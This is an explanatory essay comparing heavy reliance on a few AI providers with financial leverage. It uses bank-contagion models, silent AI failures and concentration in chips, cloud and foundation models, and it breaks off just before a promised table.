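# Does dependence on a few AI providers work like financial leverage?

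## What does it mean to call dependence on AI a form of leverage?

Companies and public bodies now hand a growing share of their daily work, such as answering customers, drafting documents and writing software, to AI systems that they neither built nor run. Most of these systems are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that other firms use as the base for many separate products. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Only a few companies, called providers, run such models and sell access to them. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on how financial regulators should treat AI, a fault in a widely used model would therefore hit every firm that relies on it at the same time.

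People who call dependence on AI a form of leverage worry that relying heavily on a few providers makes users, and perhaps a whole economy, fragile in the way that debt makes a bank fragile. Whether this is more than a figure of speech depends on the details, so it helps to look first at how bank debt works.

### Leverage in a bank

Leverage means holding assets worth several times one's own funds, so that a small fall in their value uses up those funds. Suppose a bank has 100 of assets, paid for with 5 of its own funds, which its owners put up, and 95 borrowed from depositors and other lenders. Its leverage is 100 divided by 5, or 20. If the assets gain 1%, the bank still owes 95, so the owners' 5 becomes 6, a return of 20% before interest and costs. If the assets instead lose 5%, they are worth only the 95 the bank owes, and the owners have nothing left. In general, a bank with leverage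 L has no own funds left once its assets lose 1/L of their value, which is 5% when L is 20 and 2.5% when L is 40.

These numbers are realistic. The largest European banks had a leverage ratio (own funds as a share of assets and other exposures) of 5.9% in the second quarter of 2025, according to the consultancy iason, which means leverage of about 17. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for the US Congress, found much thinner capital at the five big American investment banks. Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* quotes the Commission's figures for 2007, which put leverage as high as 40 by one measure, so a fall of less than 3% in asset values could wipe out a firm.

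### The same arithmetic at a support desk

A hypothetical company's support desk sends 950 customer cases a day to an AI system and has kept enough staff to catch and redo 50 failed cases a day. Those staff are its buffer, which absorbs losses before they spread. The desk's reliance ratio is the amount of work that passes through the AI system divided by the amount of failed work the desk can catch and redo, or 950 / 50 = 19.

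On an ordinary day the AI system gets 1% of its 950 cases wrong. The staff fix those nine or ten cases, and customers notice at most a delay. The staff can fix 50 cases a day, so the buffer runs out at an error rate of 50/950, or about 5.3%. That limit is 1/19, just as the bank's was 1/20. Above it, each further percentage point sends another nine or ten wrong answers a day to customers, so at 8% they get 26. In an outage all 950 cases fail, the staff do 50 of them, and 900 go undone.

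Customers see no difference as the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, so a manager who watches only complaints gets no warning. The ratio can also rise without the company sending more cases to the AI system. If the company lays off half of the checking staff because they have had little to do, the ratio doubles to 38 and the limit drops to 2.6%.

Dependence on AI brings gains as well as exposure. If one employee can clear ten cases a day, a firm with five employees can use AI to handle 950 cases a day, which would otherwise take 95 employees. A sensible firm might therefore accept a ratio of 19 (95 to 5), much as a sensible bank borrows.

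### Trust and reliance

The quantity in this leverage ratio is reliance, not trust. Trust is an expectation about how a system will behave, while reliance is how a person or firm uses it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers on people who make decisions with AI advice, makes the same distinction. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record, such as accepting or rejecting a recommendation. It also notes that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly.

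Some evidence suggests that how much people rely on AI can differ from how much they trust it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of risk warnings for people who seek health information from chatbots, cites experimental work in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) considered teaching assistants and instructors more credible sources than AI, but went to AI more because asking a person had social drawbacks. Interviews like these can show that this happens, but not how common it is. In a 2023 talk, *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier said that when a powerful company has no viable rival, people entrust themselves to it because they have no choice.

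A bank's leverage doesn't depend on how its managers feel about it. Similarly, a support desk with a ratio of 19 is just as exposed if its manager distrusts AI. Surveys in which people express doubts about AI are therefore poor evidence that they are safe from its failures. Trust does affect how much people keep checking AI's work and how they react after a system fails them. Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. The support desk's figure of 50 cases per day measures this ability.

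### Failures that users see and failures that they miss

An AI service has an availability failure when it stops working. Requests time out or return errors, so users know at once. In a silent failure, the service keeps answering promptly and in good grammar, but the answers get worse or become wrong, and users may not notice for weeks.

*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) makes the same division for software that routes requests to several AI providers. Faults that set off alarms get an engineer's attention within minutes, while silent ones return the normal success code and pass every health check. In one case, two processes handled the same conversation at once, and the second overwrote what the first had saved. The model kept answering from the incomplete history while every monitor reported normal service. Pandey and Singh, who work for a vendor, found the fault only because they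 happened to be running a separate test of conversational consistency. Their catalogue has just five entries, two of them silent, so it is too small to show how common such faults are.

Providers also have silent failures. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that, from 5 August 2025, sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to wrongly configured servers. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Users had been complaining since early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their complaints from normal feedback. Its own tests also missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of worse output from its programming tool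 in spring 2026 to three product changes. One of them contained a bug that human and automated code reviews and several layers of automated tests had missed.

Under the 2025 figures, a rate of 0.8% would affect about eight of the support desk's cases a day, which the staff would hardly notice. If the worst hour's rate of 16% lasted all day, it would affect 152 cases. An affected request doesn't necessarily get a wrong answer, but if one in three did, the desk would have about 51 bad cases, just over its buffer of 50.

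The longest undetected failures in this literature come from a much smaller system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures over eight weeks that left every automated indicator green in a single automated assistant. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, an error page got into the data the assistant was summarising, and the assistant reported it to its user as news of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The system had more than 4,000 automated tests, but about 70% of the failures were discovered only when a person read the output and noticed something wrong. The study covers one system with one operator, and Wu chose the incidents because they were silent, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere. But if human readers catch most failures, the desk's buffer consists largely of people whose work looks unnecessary when nothing goes wrong.

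Silent failure also raises the desk's reliance ratio above 19. The buffer of 50 assumes that staff learn which cases went wrong, for instance from complaints. Suppose instead that they have to find the errors by reading the answers, and that reading an answer takes a tenth of the time needed to redo it. Reading all 950 would take as long as redoing 95 cases, nearly twice what the staff have time for. At an error rate of 5%, they could read about 333 answers and fix the 17 bad ones they found, out of 48 in total. The buffer would then be 17 and the reliance ratio about 57, even though the only change is that nobody knows which answers are bad.

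### Matching the parts

When a bank's assets fall in value, its lenders may make a margin call, which is a demand for cash or more security, and the bank may have to sell assets to meet it. The bank may also face a run, in which many depositors or lenders withdraw at once, partly because they expect others to. The table pairs these events with their nearest counterparts in the use of AI.

| In a bank | In the use of AI | How well they match |
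|---|---|---|
| Assets | Work that passes through the AI system | Well |
| Own funds | Staff, checks and alternatives that can catch and redo failed work | Well, though hardly anyone counts them |
| Fall in asset prices | A rise in the error rate, or an outage | Partly: the service usually returns |
| Margin call | Customers and deadlines that require the work anyway | Weakly: there is no creditor and no contract to repay |
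| Run | Many users abandoning a system at once | Doubtful: a user who leaves does not drain a pool of cash that the others need |

The biggest difference between dependence on AI and financial leverage is that dependence involves no creditor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission stressed that the investment banks had borrowed much of their money overnight and had to renew the loans every day, so a lender's nervousness alone could bring a bank down. The support desk did not borrow its 950 cases from anyone. A provider can raise its prices, retire a model or close an account, which has a somewhat similar effect, but it cannot demand that the desk hand anything back. If nothing went wrong, a desk with a ratio of 57 could carry on for years, while a bank with leverage of 57 probably could not, because its lenders would look at its accounts and stop lending.

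The objection that the service usually returns applies well to outages. The 900 undone cases are still in the queue the next morning, and the AI system may clear them by lunch. The loss depends on whether the work could wait, as a refund request can but a fraud alert can't. The objection is weaker for silent failures, because wrong answers already sent to customers stay wrong after the provider fixes the fault. In that respect, a silent failure is more like a bad loan than an outage is.

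Even in finance, economists and officials disagree about part of the mechanism. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed studies of the 2008 crisis suggesting that indebted firms could send prices spiralling downward by selling assets to cut their debts. Some of the officials it interviewed had seen such spirals, but others generally had not. The closest technical parallel in AI is what engineers call a retry storm. When a provider returned a momentary error during Pandey and Singh's tests, all 100 of their automated agents retried at the same fixed interval, and together they hit the provider's request limit each time. A quarter of the requests failed permanently, although the original fault was brief. Because all 100 agents belonged to one test campaign, the tests show how a reaction can enlarge a fault, but not that the damage spreads from one firm to another.

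### The claim in four parts

To call dependence on AI a form of leverage is to make four claims at once:

1. Reliance brings gains in good times. Users get more work done for each person they employ, which is why they take on the exposure.
2. The buffer is thin. Users can catch and redo only a small part of what they pass through AI systems.
3. The buffer shrinks while all goes well. Quiet periods persuade people to check less, hire fewer checkers and let their own skills go.
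4. One failure forces reactions that harm others, including people and firms that the original fault never touched.

Versions of this comparison already exist. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) presents an economic model that treats a person's unaided skill as collateral and unchecked AI-assisted work as debt. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the EU's financial watchdog, the European Systemic Risk Board, describes excessive trust in AI, dependence on a small number of providers and sudden loss of confidence as possible sources of crisis. It uses "leverage" only to mean ordinary borrowing, however.

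The four claims need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false. Many efficient businesses gain in good times and have a thin buffer, and they recover from their occasional bad weeks. A shrinking buffer would mean that bad weeks get worse the longer they take to come. In a financial kind of crisis, harm also has to spread through people's reactions. Such spreading is easy to confuse with a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many systems fail together. If a thousand support desks use the same model and it goes down, each has 900 undone cases on the same day. That could be very costly even if no desk harms another.

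## How does a small loss become a financial crisis?

In a financial crisis, losses spread to institutions that had no part in the original fault, and the total can be far larger than the loss that started it. Losses on American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records, came to several hundred billion dollars in 2007 and 2008. That was about 5% of the value of the stock market, according to Brunnermeier and Pedersen in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, while the stock market lost more than 8 trillion dollars. Some of that fall reflected a recession that would have hurt share prices anyway, so the comparison overstates the amplification. But the gap is still large, and economists have proposed several channels that can work together to produce it.

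### Banks that owe each other money

When a bank fails, it can't repay other banks in full, and a large enough loss can make them fail too. *Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) works out when this happens in a model economy of four regions, A, B, C and D. Each region's bank keeps some of its deposits in cash and puts the rest into long projects, which pay well if completed but bring in little if scrapped early. The share of customers who want their money early varies by region. In a normal year these differences cancel out, so the banks insure one another by holding deposits in one another. A bank with many early withdrawals draws on its deposit in a region with few.

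Some illustrative figures that fit the model's equations show how this insurance can backfire. Each bank has 100 of customers' deposits, with 50 in cash and 50 in projects. The projects will yield 75 on completion, but only 12.5 if the bank scraps them now. Half of the customers usually want their money early and receive 50 between them, while the other half wait and share the 75. Each bank also holds a deposit of 25 in the next bank in a ring, with A's in B, B's in C, C's in D and D's in A. If the customers who can wait expect to share less than 50, they will withdraw now as well, which is a run. To avoid a run, a bank that needs cash can therefore scrap at most a third of its projects, which gives it a buffer of about 4.2.

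Suppose that 56 of every 100 customers in region A want their money early, while the other regions have the usual 50. The four banks together hold 200 in cash and face demands for 206. No bank wants to scrap projects, so each tries to take back its deposit from its neighbour. These withdrawals cancel out, and bank A gets no help. It needs 6 but can raise only 5.2 (slightly more than usual, because fewer of its customers are waiting), so the rest of its customers run and it fails. Even after scrapping everything, it can pay at most 70% of what it owes. Bank D had 25 deposited in A and loses 7.5, more than its buffer, so it fails too. Bank C then loses 9 on its deposit in D, and bank B loses more than 9 on its deposit in C.

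By the end, all four banks have scrapped all their projects, and their customers get 250 in total instead of the 500 they would have received in a normal year. An extra demand for 6 has led to a loss of 250, because the banks got only 50 from scrapping projects that would have yielded 300. Most of the damage therefore came from the banks' hurried reactions.

The pattern of deposits matters as much as the size of the shock. If each bank holds 12.5 in each of the other three, A's failure costs each of them about 3.4, which their buffers can absorb, so the crisis stops there. If the banks hold deposits only in pairs, A with B and C with D, the crisis can't spread past B. The ring is dangerous because each bank has a single exposure too large for its buffer, and the deposits link all four banks. Allen and Gale deliberately left out other channels of contagion and assumed that the banks had assigned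 the shock zero probability.

### Links that absorb small losses and spread large ones

Real banking systems have many more links than a ring. In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2008) simulated 1,000 banks with random links between them. Every bank had own funds equal to 4% of its assets and had lent 20% of its assets to other banks, split equally among its borrowers. A bank with four borrowers has lent 5% of its assets to each, so one default ruins it. With eight borrowers, it has lent 2.5% to each and can survive one default, but not two. In each run, Gai and Kapadia picked a bank at random, wiped out all its assets outside the banking system, and counted a crisis if more than 5% of banks failed.

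With an average of three or four links per bank, about 80% of simulation runs ended in a crisis. With more than eight links, a crisis occurred in at most five of 1,000 runs, but each one brought down every bank. More links make each exposure smaller, so most first failures don't spread. But if several weak banks fail, those links leave the survivors exposed to two or more failed borrowers at once.

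Gai and Kapadia call such systems "robust-yet-fragile". One could survive a hundred bank failures unharmed and collapse at the next, even if that failure looked no different beforehand. In the version of their paper that the Bank of England published in 2010, they argued that the financial system's ability to withstand fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its strength.

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) derives how large a shock a network of banks can absorb before all of them fail. If each of n banks has spare cash s after paying depositors and other creditors who come first, the limit is n × s, so twenty banks with 5 each to spare can absorb 100. Suppose that all of them have lent large and equal sums to one another. If one bank suffers a shock of 90, the others share the loss and only that bank fails,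 but if the shock is 110, all twenty fail. If four banks suffer shocks at once, the limit for each falls to 25.

A system of nearly separate clusters withstands a large shock better than a densely linked one, because the failed bank's depositors and other outside creditors absorb part of the loss and the banks in other clusters survive. Dense links are therefore the safest arrangement when a shock is below the limit, but among the least safe when it is above.

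### How much harm defaults do by themselves

These models show that chains of defaults can happen, but not how much they add to losses in practice. In *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, Glasserman and Young (2013) compared expected losses in a banking system with what they would be if the same banks had no links to one another. They proved that links can raise expected losses by at most a fraction of about δ / (1 − β). Here δ is the average chance that a bank's losses outside the banking system wipe out its own funds, and β is the largest share of any bank's debts that it owes to other financial institutions.

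From 2011 stress tests of large European banks, Glasserman and Young estimated β, the largest share of any bank's debts owed to other banks in the network, at 0.43. If each bank has at most a 1% chance of failing through its own losses, links between banks add no more than 0.01 / (1 − 0.43), or 1.75%, to expected losses. Bankruptcy may also destroy value, for example through legal fees and disruption, but even if every euro that a failed bank couldn't pay destroyed another 50 cents, links would add at most 4.2%. They also calculated that a typical large European bank couldn't cause a group of other banks to fail through defaults alone if the group's combined capital was more than 3.2 times that bank's capital.

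This is a serious objection to the idea that banks simply fall like dominoes, but it has limits. The bound applies to average losses, and a rare collapse of the whole system can add little to an average. The bound is also looser when banks are weak. If the chance of failure were 20% instead of 1%, the same formula would allow links between banks to raise average losses by as much as 35%. Acemoglu and colleagues also object that Glasserman and Young's model leaves out creditors who must be paid before other banks, which in effect limits how large a shock can be.

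Glasserman and Young argue that contagion can cause large losses, but only when something besides default is involved, such as forced sales, lenders who stop lending, or a loss of confidence.

### Selling to get back to the old ratio

A bank that has lost money can harm others without defaulting. The bank in the earlier example has assets of 100, own funds of 5 and debts of 95. If its assets fall by 2% to 98, its own funds fall to 3 and its leverage rises from 20 to almost 33. To return to a leverage of 20, it can hold only 3 × 20 = 60 of assets, so it sells 38 and uses the money to repay debt.

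A bank that keeps its leverage at L must sell assets worth L − 1 times its loss, so at leverage of 20, a loss of 2 leads to sales of 38. *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2008) gives an example with leverage of 10, in which a fall of 1 in the value of a bank's assets forces it to sell 9. The same bank buys 9 more when its assets rise by 1.

If these sales push prices down, every other holder of the same assets loses money. How far the process goes depends on how easily other investors can absorb the sales. Suppose banks with leverage of 20 lose 3 for every 100 of assets sold. The first 38 of sales then costs them 1.14, which forces another 21.7 of sales, and the rounds continue until total sales reach about 88. If they lose 5 for every 100 sold, the total is 760. If they lose more than 100/19, or about 5.3, each round is larger than the last, and the selling stops only when buyers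 without much debt step in. These figures assume that prices respond evenly throughout, which doesn't happen in real markets, but they show why a crisis can be far larger when other investors are slightly less willing to buy.

Adrian and Shin tested whether firms behave like this by comparing leverage with total assets in American quarterly data from 1963 to 2006. When households' assets rose in value, their leverage fell, as it does when the owner doesn't react. Commercial banks kept their leverage roughly constant. Securities dealers, including the big Wall Street investment banks, raised their leverage as their assets grew and cut it as their assets shrank. The dealers were therefore buying more in booms and selling more in slumps than they would have if they had kept their leverage constant. By the time Adrian and Shin revised their paper in January 2009, all five investment banks whose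 accounts they studied had collapsed, sold themselves to a rival or turned into ordinary bank groups.

Lenders can start the same process without any loss. A trader who buys securities on credit has to put up part of the price, called the margin. With $5 of their own money and a 5% margin, a trader can hold $100 of securities. If lenders raise the margin to 10%, the trader has to sell half of them. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe two loops that reinforce each other. In one, falling prices cause losses, which force sales and push prices down further. In the other, sales make prices more volatile and securities harder to sell, so lenders raise margins, which forces more sales. During the stock market crash of October 1987, the margin on a contract to trade an American share index rose from about $5,000 to $15,000, so the same cash supported only a third as many contracts.

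Brunnermeier and Pedersen find that, because the loops reinforce themselves, a market can have two stable states: one where trading is easy and margins are low, and another where trading is hard and margins are high. A small loss can tip the market from the first state to the second.

There is some evidence for such spirals, but it is patchy. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite work by Mitchell, Pedersen and Pulvino on convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. When the hedge funds that traded these bonds lost capital, the bonds' prices moved well away from what they should have been worth. The US Government Accountability Office's interviews about the 2008 crisis gave mixed evidence.

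### Holding the same things

Forced sales also harm institutions that own the same assets as the seller, even if they neither borrowed from it nor lent to it. Suppose the bank's loss of 2 came from a loan that no other bank had made, and it raised the 38 by selling bonds. A second bank has 100 of the same bonds and own funds of 5. If the sale pushes the price of the bonds down by 1%, the second bank loses 1 and must sell 19 to return to leverage of 20.

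In August 2007, hedge funds that had separately built similar portfolios lost money together within days, although the wider market was fairly calm. Many of them used computer models to buy shares that looked cheap and bet against shares that looked expensive, so that moves in the whole market would cancel out. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares the returns of such a strategy from 3 to 14 August with the path of prices in a model where many traders sell the same holdings at once. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also cite the episode as one in which traders' funding drove prices more than news about companies did.

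Institutions with the same holdings can lose money together even if no one is forced to sell. If house prices fall across a country, for example, every mortgage lender loses money directly. Glasserman and Young's results imply that if banks' outside losses tend to coincide, several banks are more likely to fail together from those losses than because one of them brought down the rest. This further weakens the case that crises spread by one bank's failure causing the next. Their 2016 survey of research on contagion includes common exposures among the main factors, together with leverage and short-term borrowing.

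Contagion is hard to tell from a common cause afterwards, since both leave many failures close together. An investigator has to ask whether the later victims would have suffered if the earlier ones had not reacted. In the example of the two banks, the second would have been fine if the first had not sold, but a lender whose own borrowers defaulted would have lost money anyway.

### Debt that nobody checks

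Some of the debt that banks issue circulates almost like cash. The economists Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström argue that it can circulate this way because nobody has a reason to find out exactly what assets back it. They call such debt information-insensitive.

Suppose someone borrows 80 against bonds that are almost certainly worth 100. There is a 1% chance that the bonds are worth only 50, in which case the lender loses 30. A lender who doesn't investigate therefore expects to lose 0.3. If investigating costs 1, it isn't worth doing, so lenders accept the bonds without checking them, which makes lending quick and cheap. Because nobody investigates, nobody needs to worry that the other side of a deal knows more.

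Then bad news about some bonds raises the chance from 1% to 10%. The expected loss is now 3, which is more than the cost of investigating. In this example, investigating becomes worthwhile once the chance passes 1 in 30, so modest news can make a whole market start checking. Many lenders now want to examine the same complicated bonds, and few people know how. Lenders who haven't checked also start to fear that better-informed lenders have refused the bonds they are being offered. Lenders can avoid both problems by lending only 50, which is safe even if the bonds are bad. Borrowers who relied on 80 must then find the other 30 elsewhere, even though nine in ten of their bonds are still good.

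This helps to explain how losses on one kind of mortgage could freeze lending against many other securities. Lenders have learned something real but don't yet know which bonds it concerns, unlike in a bank run driven only by fear of other people's withdrawals. This explanation is harder to test than a chain of defaults, because nobody records how carefully lenders were checking the bonds before the news arrived.

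Doubts about a bank's ability to pay can also spread through its creditors' accounts, even while they keep lending. A bank that owes 100 and has assets of 102 can still pay, but its creditors may already value its debt at 98.5 because it has so little capital left to absorb losses. They must then record a loss of 1.5, which reduces their own capital and may lead other institutions to doubt them in turn. Glasserman and Young model this process and expect it to matter considerably more than defaults. They cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, that about two-thirds of the losses caused by weak trading partners in the crisis came from such markdowns and about a third from actual defaults.

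### Calm that breeds risk

In each of these channels, a shock does more harm if buffers are thin, and the American economist Hyman Minsky argued that good times make them thin. He sorted borrowers by how they could repay. Cautious borrowers have enough income to pay the interest and repay the loan. Bolder borrowers can pay only the interest and count on taking out a new loan when the old one falls due. The most fragile borrowers can't pay even the interest and depend on their assets rising in price, which Minsky called Ponzi finance. In a long run of good years, the bolder borrowers prosper and the lenders who refuse them lose business, so the economy drifts towards fragile borrowing.

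Yale economist John Geanakoplos described a similar process as a leverage cycle, in which the down payment that lenders demand matters more than the interest rate. In calm times, lenders accept small down payments. If they ask for 5%, the most optimistic buyers can hold assets worth 20 times their own money, and they bid prices up. Then bad news arrives that also makes the future harder to predict. The optimists, who have borrowed the most, lose most of their money. If lenders now ask for 20%, the optimists can hold assets worth only five times the money they have left. Less optimistic buyers have to take over the rest, so the price falls by more than the news alone would justify.

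Risk rules can make this cycle part of a bank's routine. Suppose a bank keeps enough of its own funds to cover the worst fall in asset values it thinks plausible, judging from how much prices have moved recently. If it expects a fall of at most 10%, it can have leverage of 10. After a few quiet years, it may expect at most 5%, which permits leverage of 20, or 2.5%, which permits 40. *Intermediary Leverage Cycles and Financial Stability* (Adrian and Boyarchenko, 2013) describes how financial firms raise their leverage in booms, when prices tend to be steady, and have to cut it sharply when prices become volatile.

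### Which channels could work for AI?

Common holdings have the closest counterpart in AI, because firms that use the same model share its faults. A researcher could measure this exposure by checking whether different firms' AI systems, including those from different providers, make the same mistakes at the same time. Simultaneous mistakes would show only a common-mode failure, and to show contagion the researcher would have to find harm at firms that didn't use the faulty system.

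Such harm could spread directly between firms because they take in one another's work. Suppose a company can catch and redo 50 failed cases a day, and a contractor uses an AI system to handle 200 of its cases a day. If the system gets 30% of them wrong, the company receives 60 bad cases, 10 more than it can redo, from a system it may not have chosen or heard of. By analogy with Gai and Kapadia's test for banks, a firm is vulnerable if failed work from a single supplier can exceed the amount it can catch and redo. Applying this test would require knowing which firms take in work from which others and how much each can redo. Work differs from a bank deposit, though, because the firm that receives it can often reject it, delay it or send it back.

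The theory of unchecked debt may also fit, since it doesn't depend on leverage. If checking an answer costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 30, checking is worthwhile only when users think the error rate is above 1 in 30. A publicised failure that made them suspect a rate of 10% would give them all a reason to check at once, and many would lack the staff to do it. Doubt would have spread beyond the faulty system if customers of systems that worked perfectly also started checking, or halted work that depends on AI. If only the faulty system's customers started checking, they would be responding to their own problem. Whether users would abandon AI systems in a run is a separate question.

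Forced selling has the weakest parallel in AI dependence. No lender makes a firm restore its reliance ratio, and a firm that stops using an AI system doesn't make the system less valuable to others. Something similar could happen only if firms needed the same scarce fallback, such as temporary staff or a rival provider's computing capacity. The limit described by Acemoglu and colleagues would then have a rough parallel, because rivals could absorb a failed provider's work as long as it was less than their total spare capacity. The evidence would be longer waits, higher prices or more errors for customers whose own provider had not failed, and these effects would grow with the amount of work that moved.

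Minsky's argument does not depend on these links between firms, and it matches the claim that AI users' buffers shrink while all goes well. Geanakoplos's cycle would also require firms to rebuild their buffers, or cut their reliance, abruptly after a shock. Adrian and Shin could look for that pattern among investment banks because the banks filed accounts with regulators every quarter. AI users don't report their buffers to regulators, so a researcher would first have to estimate them from payrolls, job advertisements or surveys.

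## How many independent suppliers of AI are there?

AI users' exposure to the same faults depends on how many independent suppliers there are, and counting the companies that sell AI overstates that number. Rival providers often buy chips from the same designer and rent data centres from the same cloud companies. Their models may also make the same mistakes, so a second supplier may protect a user less than it seems to.

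Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish two kinds of failure. In a single-model failure, many institutions depend on one model and suffer from its errors together. In a multi-model failure, separate models fail together, for example because their developers trained them on similar data. Market shares help measure the risk of single-model failure, but researchers have to compare models' mistakes to measure the risk of multi-model failure.

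### A measure of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares. If four suppliers have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the HHI is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index, here 3.3. Competition authorities usually use percentages (40 rather than 0.4), which turns 0.30 into 3,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

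The HHI also measures common exposure, because it equals the chance that two pieces of work picked at random from the whole market depend on the same supplier. In the example, that chance is 30%.

Published figures on AI usually give only the combined share of the largest few suppliers, but that is enough to calculate an upper limit on the effective number of suppliers. If three companies hold 79% of a market, the HHI is lowest when each has 26.3% and all the others are tiny. The HHI is then 3 × 0.263² = 0.21, the same as for 4.8 equal suppliers. If the three have unequal shares, or the others are not tiny, the effective number is lower than 4.8.

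### Chips, memory and data centres

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models, and applications. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, considers specialised chips the most concentrated part.

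Nvidia dominates the design of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a market note from a Japanese bank, puts its market share at more than 80%. That share may overstate how much AI depends on Nvidia, because Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres rather than for sale. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely thanks to its own chips. Epoch AI warns that the uncertainty in such estimates is often significant, since most companies don't disclose how many chips they sell.

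Using alternatives to Nvidia can make AI companies depend on their rivals. Epoch AI (2026) noted that Broadcom, which helps Google develop its chips, planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic. That would give Anthropic another source of chips, but it would also make it depend on technology from Google, which sells competing models.

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon compete in designing chips, but they amount to much less than four independent sources of supply because they depend on the same few manufacturers. All four rely mainly on TSMC of Taiwan to make their most advanced chips. Those chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a very fast type of memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

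Any harm from concentration among chip makers would come slowly, though. If TSMC stopped production tomorrow, every chip already in a data centre would keep running. Providers would struggle to replace old chips and add new ones, which over months or years could raise prices and leave less spare capacity for a crisis. A sudden failure would need another cause, such as a security flaw in a widely used chip or its control software. Data centre operators matter more day to day, because a fault at one of them can stop a service within minutes.

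Five companies own most of the equipment in those data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's total, though the shares of OpenAI and Anthropic may grow quickly. The rest could in principle run a substitute for a failed model, but its owners already use it for other work. According to MUFG's note, about 75% of the most advanced AI computing power is also in one country, the United States, whose government could restrict much of it at once.

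The best figures on which firms rent from which suppliers cover British finance, because regulators there ask firms directly. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three cloud companies made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey's 2026 edition, puts the top three at 79% of firms' cloud and computing relationships. Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so the six-point rise may not mean much. The high share itself is easier to trust, because the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), an international survey, also found that the top three cloud companies serve more than 80% of the industry. British regulators now scrutinise large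 cloud companies directly, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026).

### Foundation models

Estimates for foundation models vary much more, and the highest come from investors. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a total of 88%. Menlo's stake gives it a reason to make Anthropic look successful, but that would distort the ranking of the three companies more than their combined share. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, also cites a figure of more than 80% for three providers' share of deployments.

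The Bank of England's survey found a much lower share. In 2024, the top three companies made up 44% of the model providers that British financial firms named. According to the Financial Stability Board, their share was 18% in 2022. But the Bank counted mentions, while Menlo measured spending. A firm that did 95% of its AI work with one provider and 5% with another would add one mention for each. The survey also covered AI of every kind, including older systems built for a single task, and foundation models made up only 17% of the uses that firms reported. Menlo's figure covers only language models, so it could still be right.

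The Cambridge survey, which was not run by an investor in AI providers, found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The three American companies lead here too. But the four percentages add up to 183, so many firms must use more than one provider, and at least 33% (76 + 57 − 100) must use both OpenAI and Google. These figures are compatible with the spending figures, because a firm may send nearly all its work to one provider and still have an account with another.

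Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms considered most important in 2026, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. These answers are as relevant to the firms' buffers as to their suppliers. A firm can learn little from a supplier's assurance about a fault that the supplier has also missed, as Anthropic did for weeks in 2025.

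### The software in between

Many applications reach a model through software that picks the model, passes on the request and returns the answer, and through services that handle logins and network traffic. Much of this software is free to download, so sales figures are a poor guide to how many firms use each piece. The Financial Stability Board points out that financial firms rely heavily on free software libraries written by outsiders, and have little recourse if one contains a serious bug. Firms also depend on companies they have no contract with, such as their suppliers' suppliers, and the Board considers this one of the hardest parts of the chain to assess.

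A firm may add a shared dependence while trying to spread its risk. If it buys access to three providers and uses one routing program to switch between them, a failure of that program cuts off its access to all three.

The table applies the HHI calculation to the layers with published shares. The last column is an upper limit because the published figures usually don't show how unequal the leaders' shares are.

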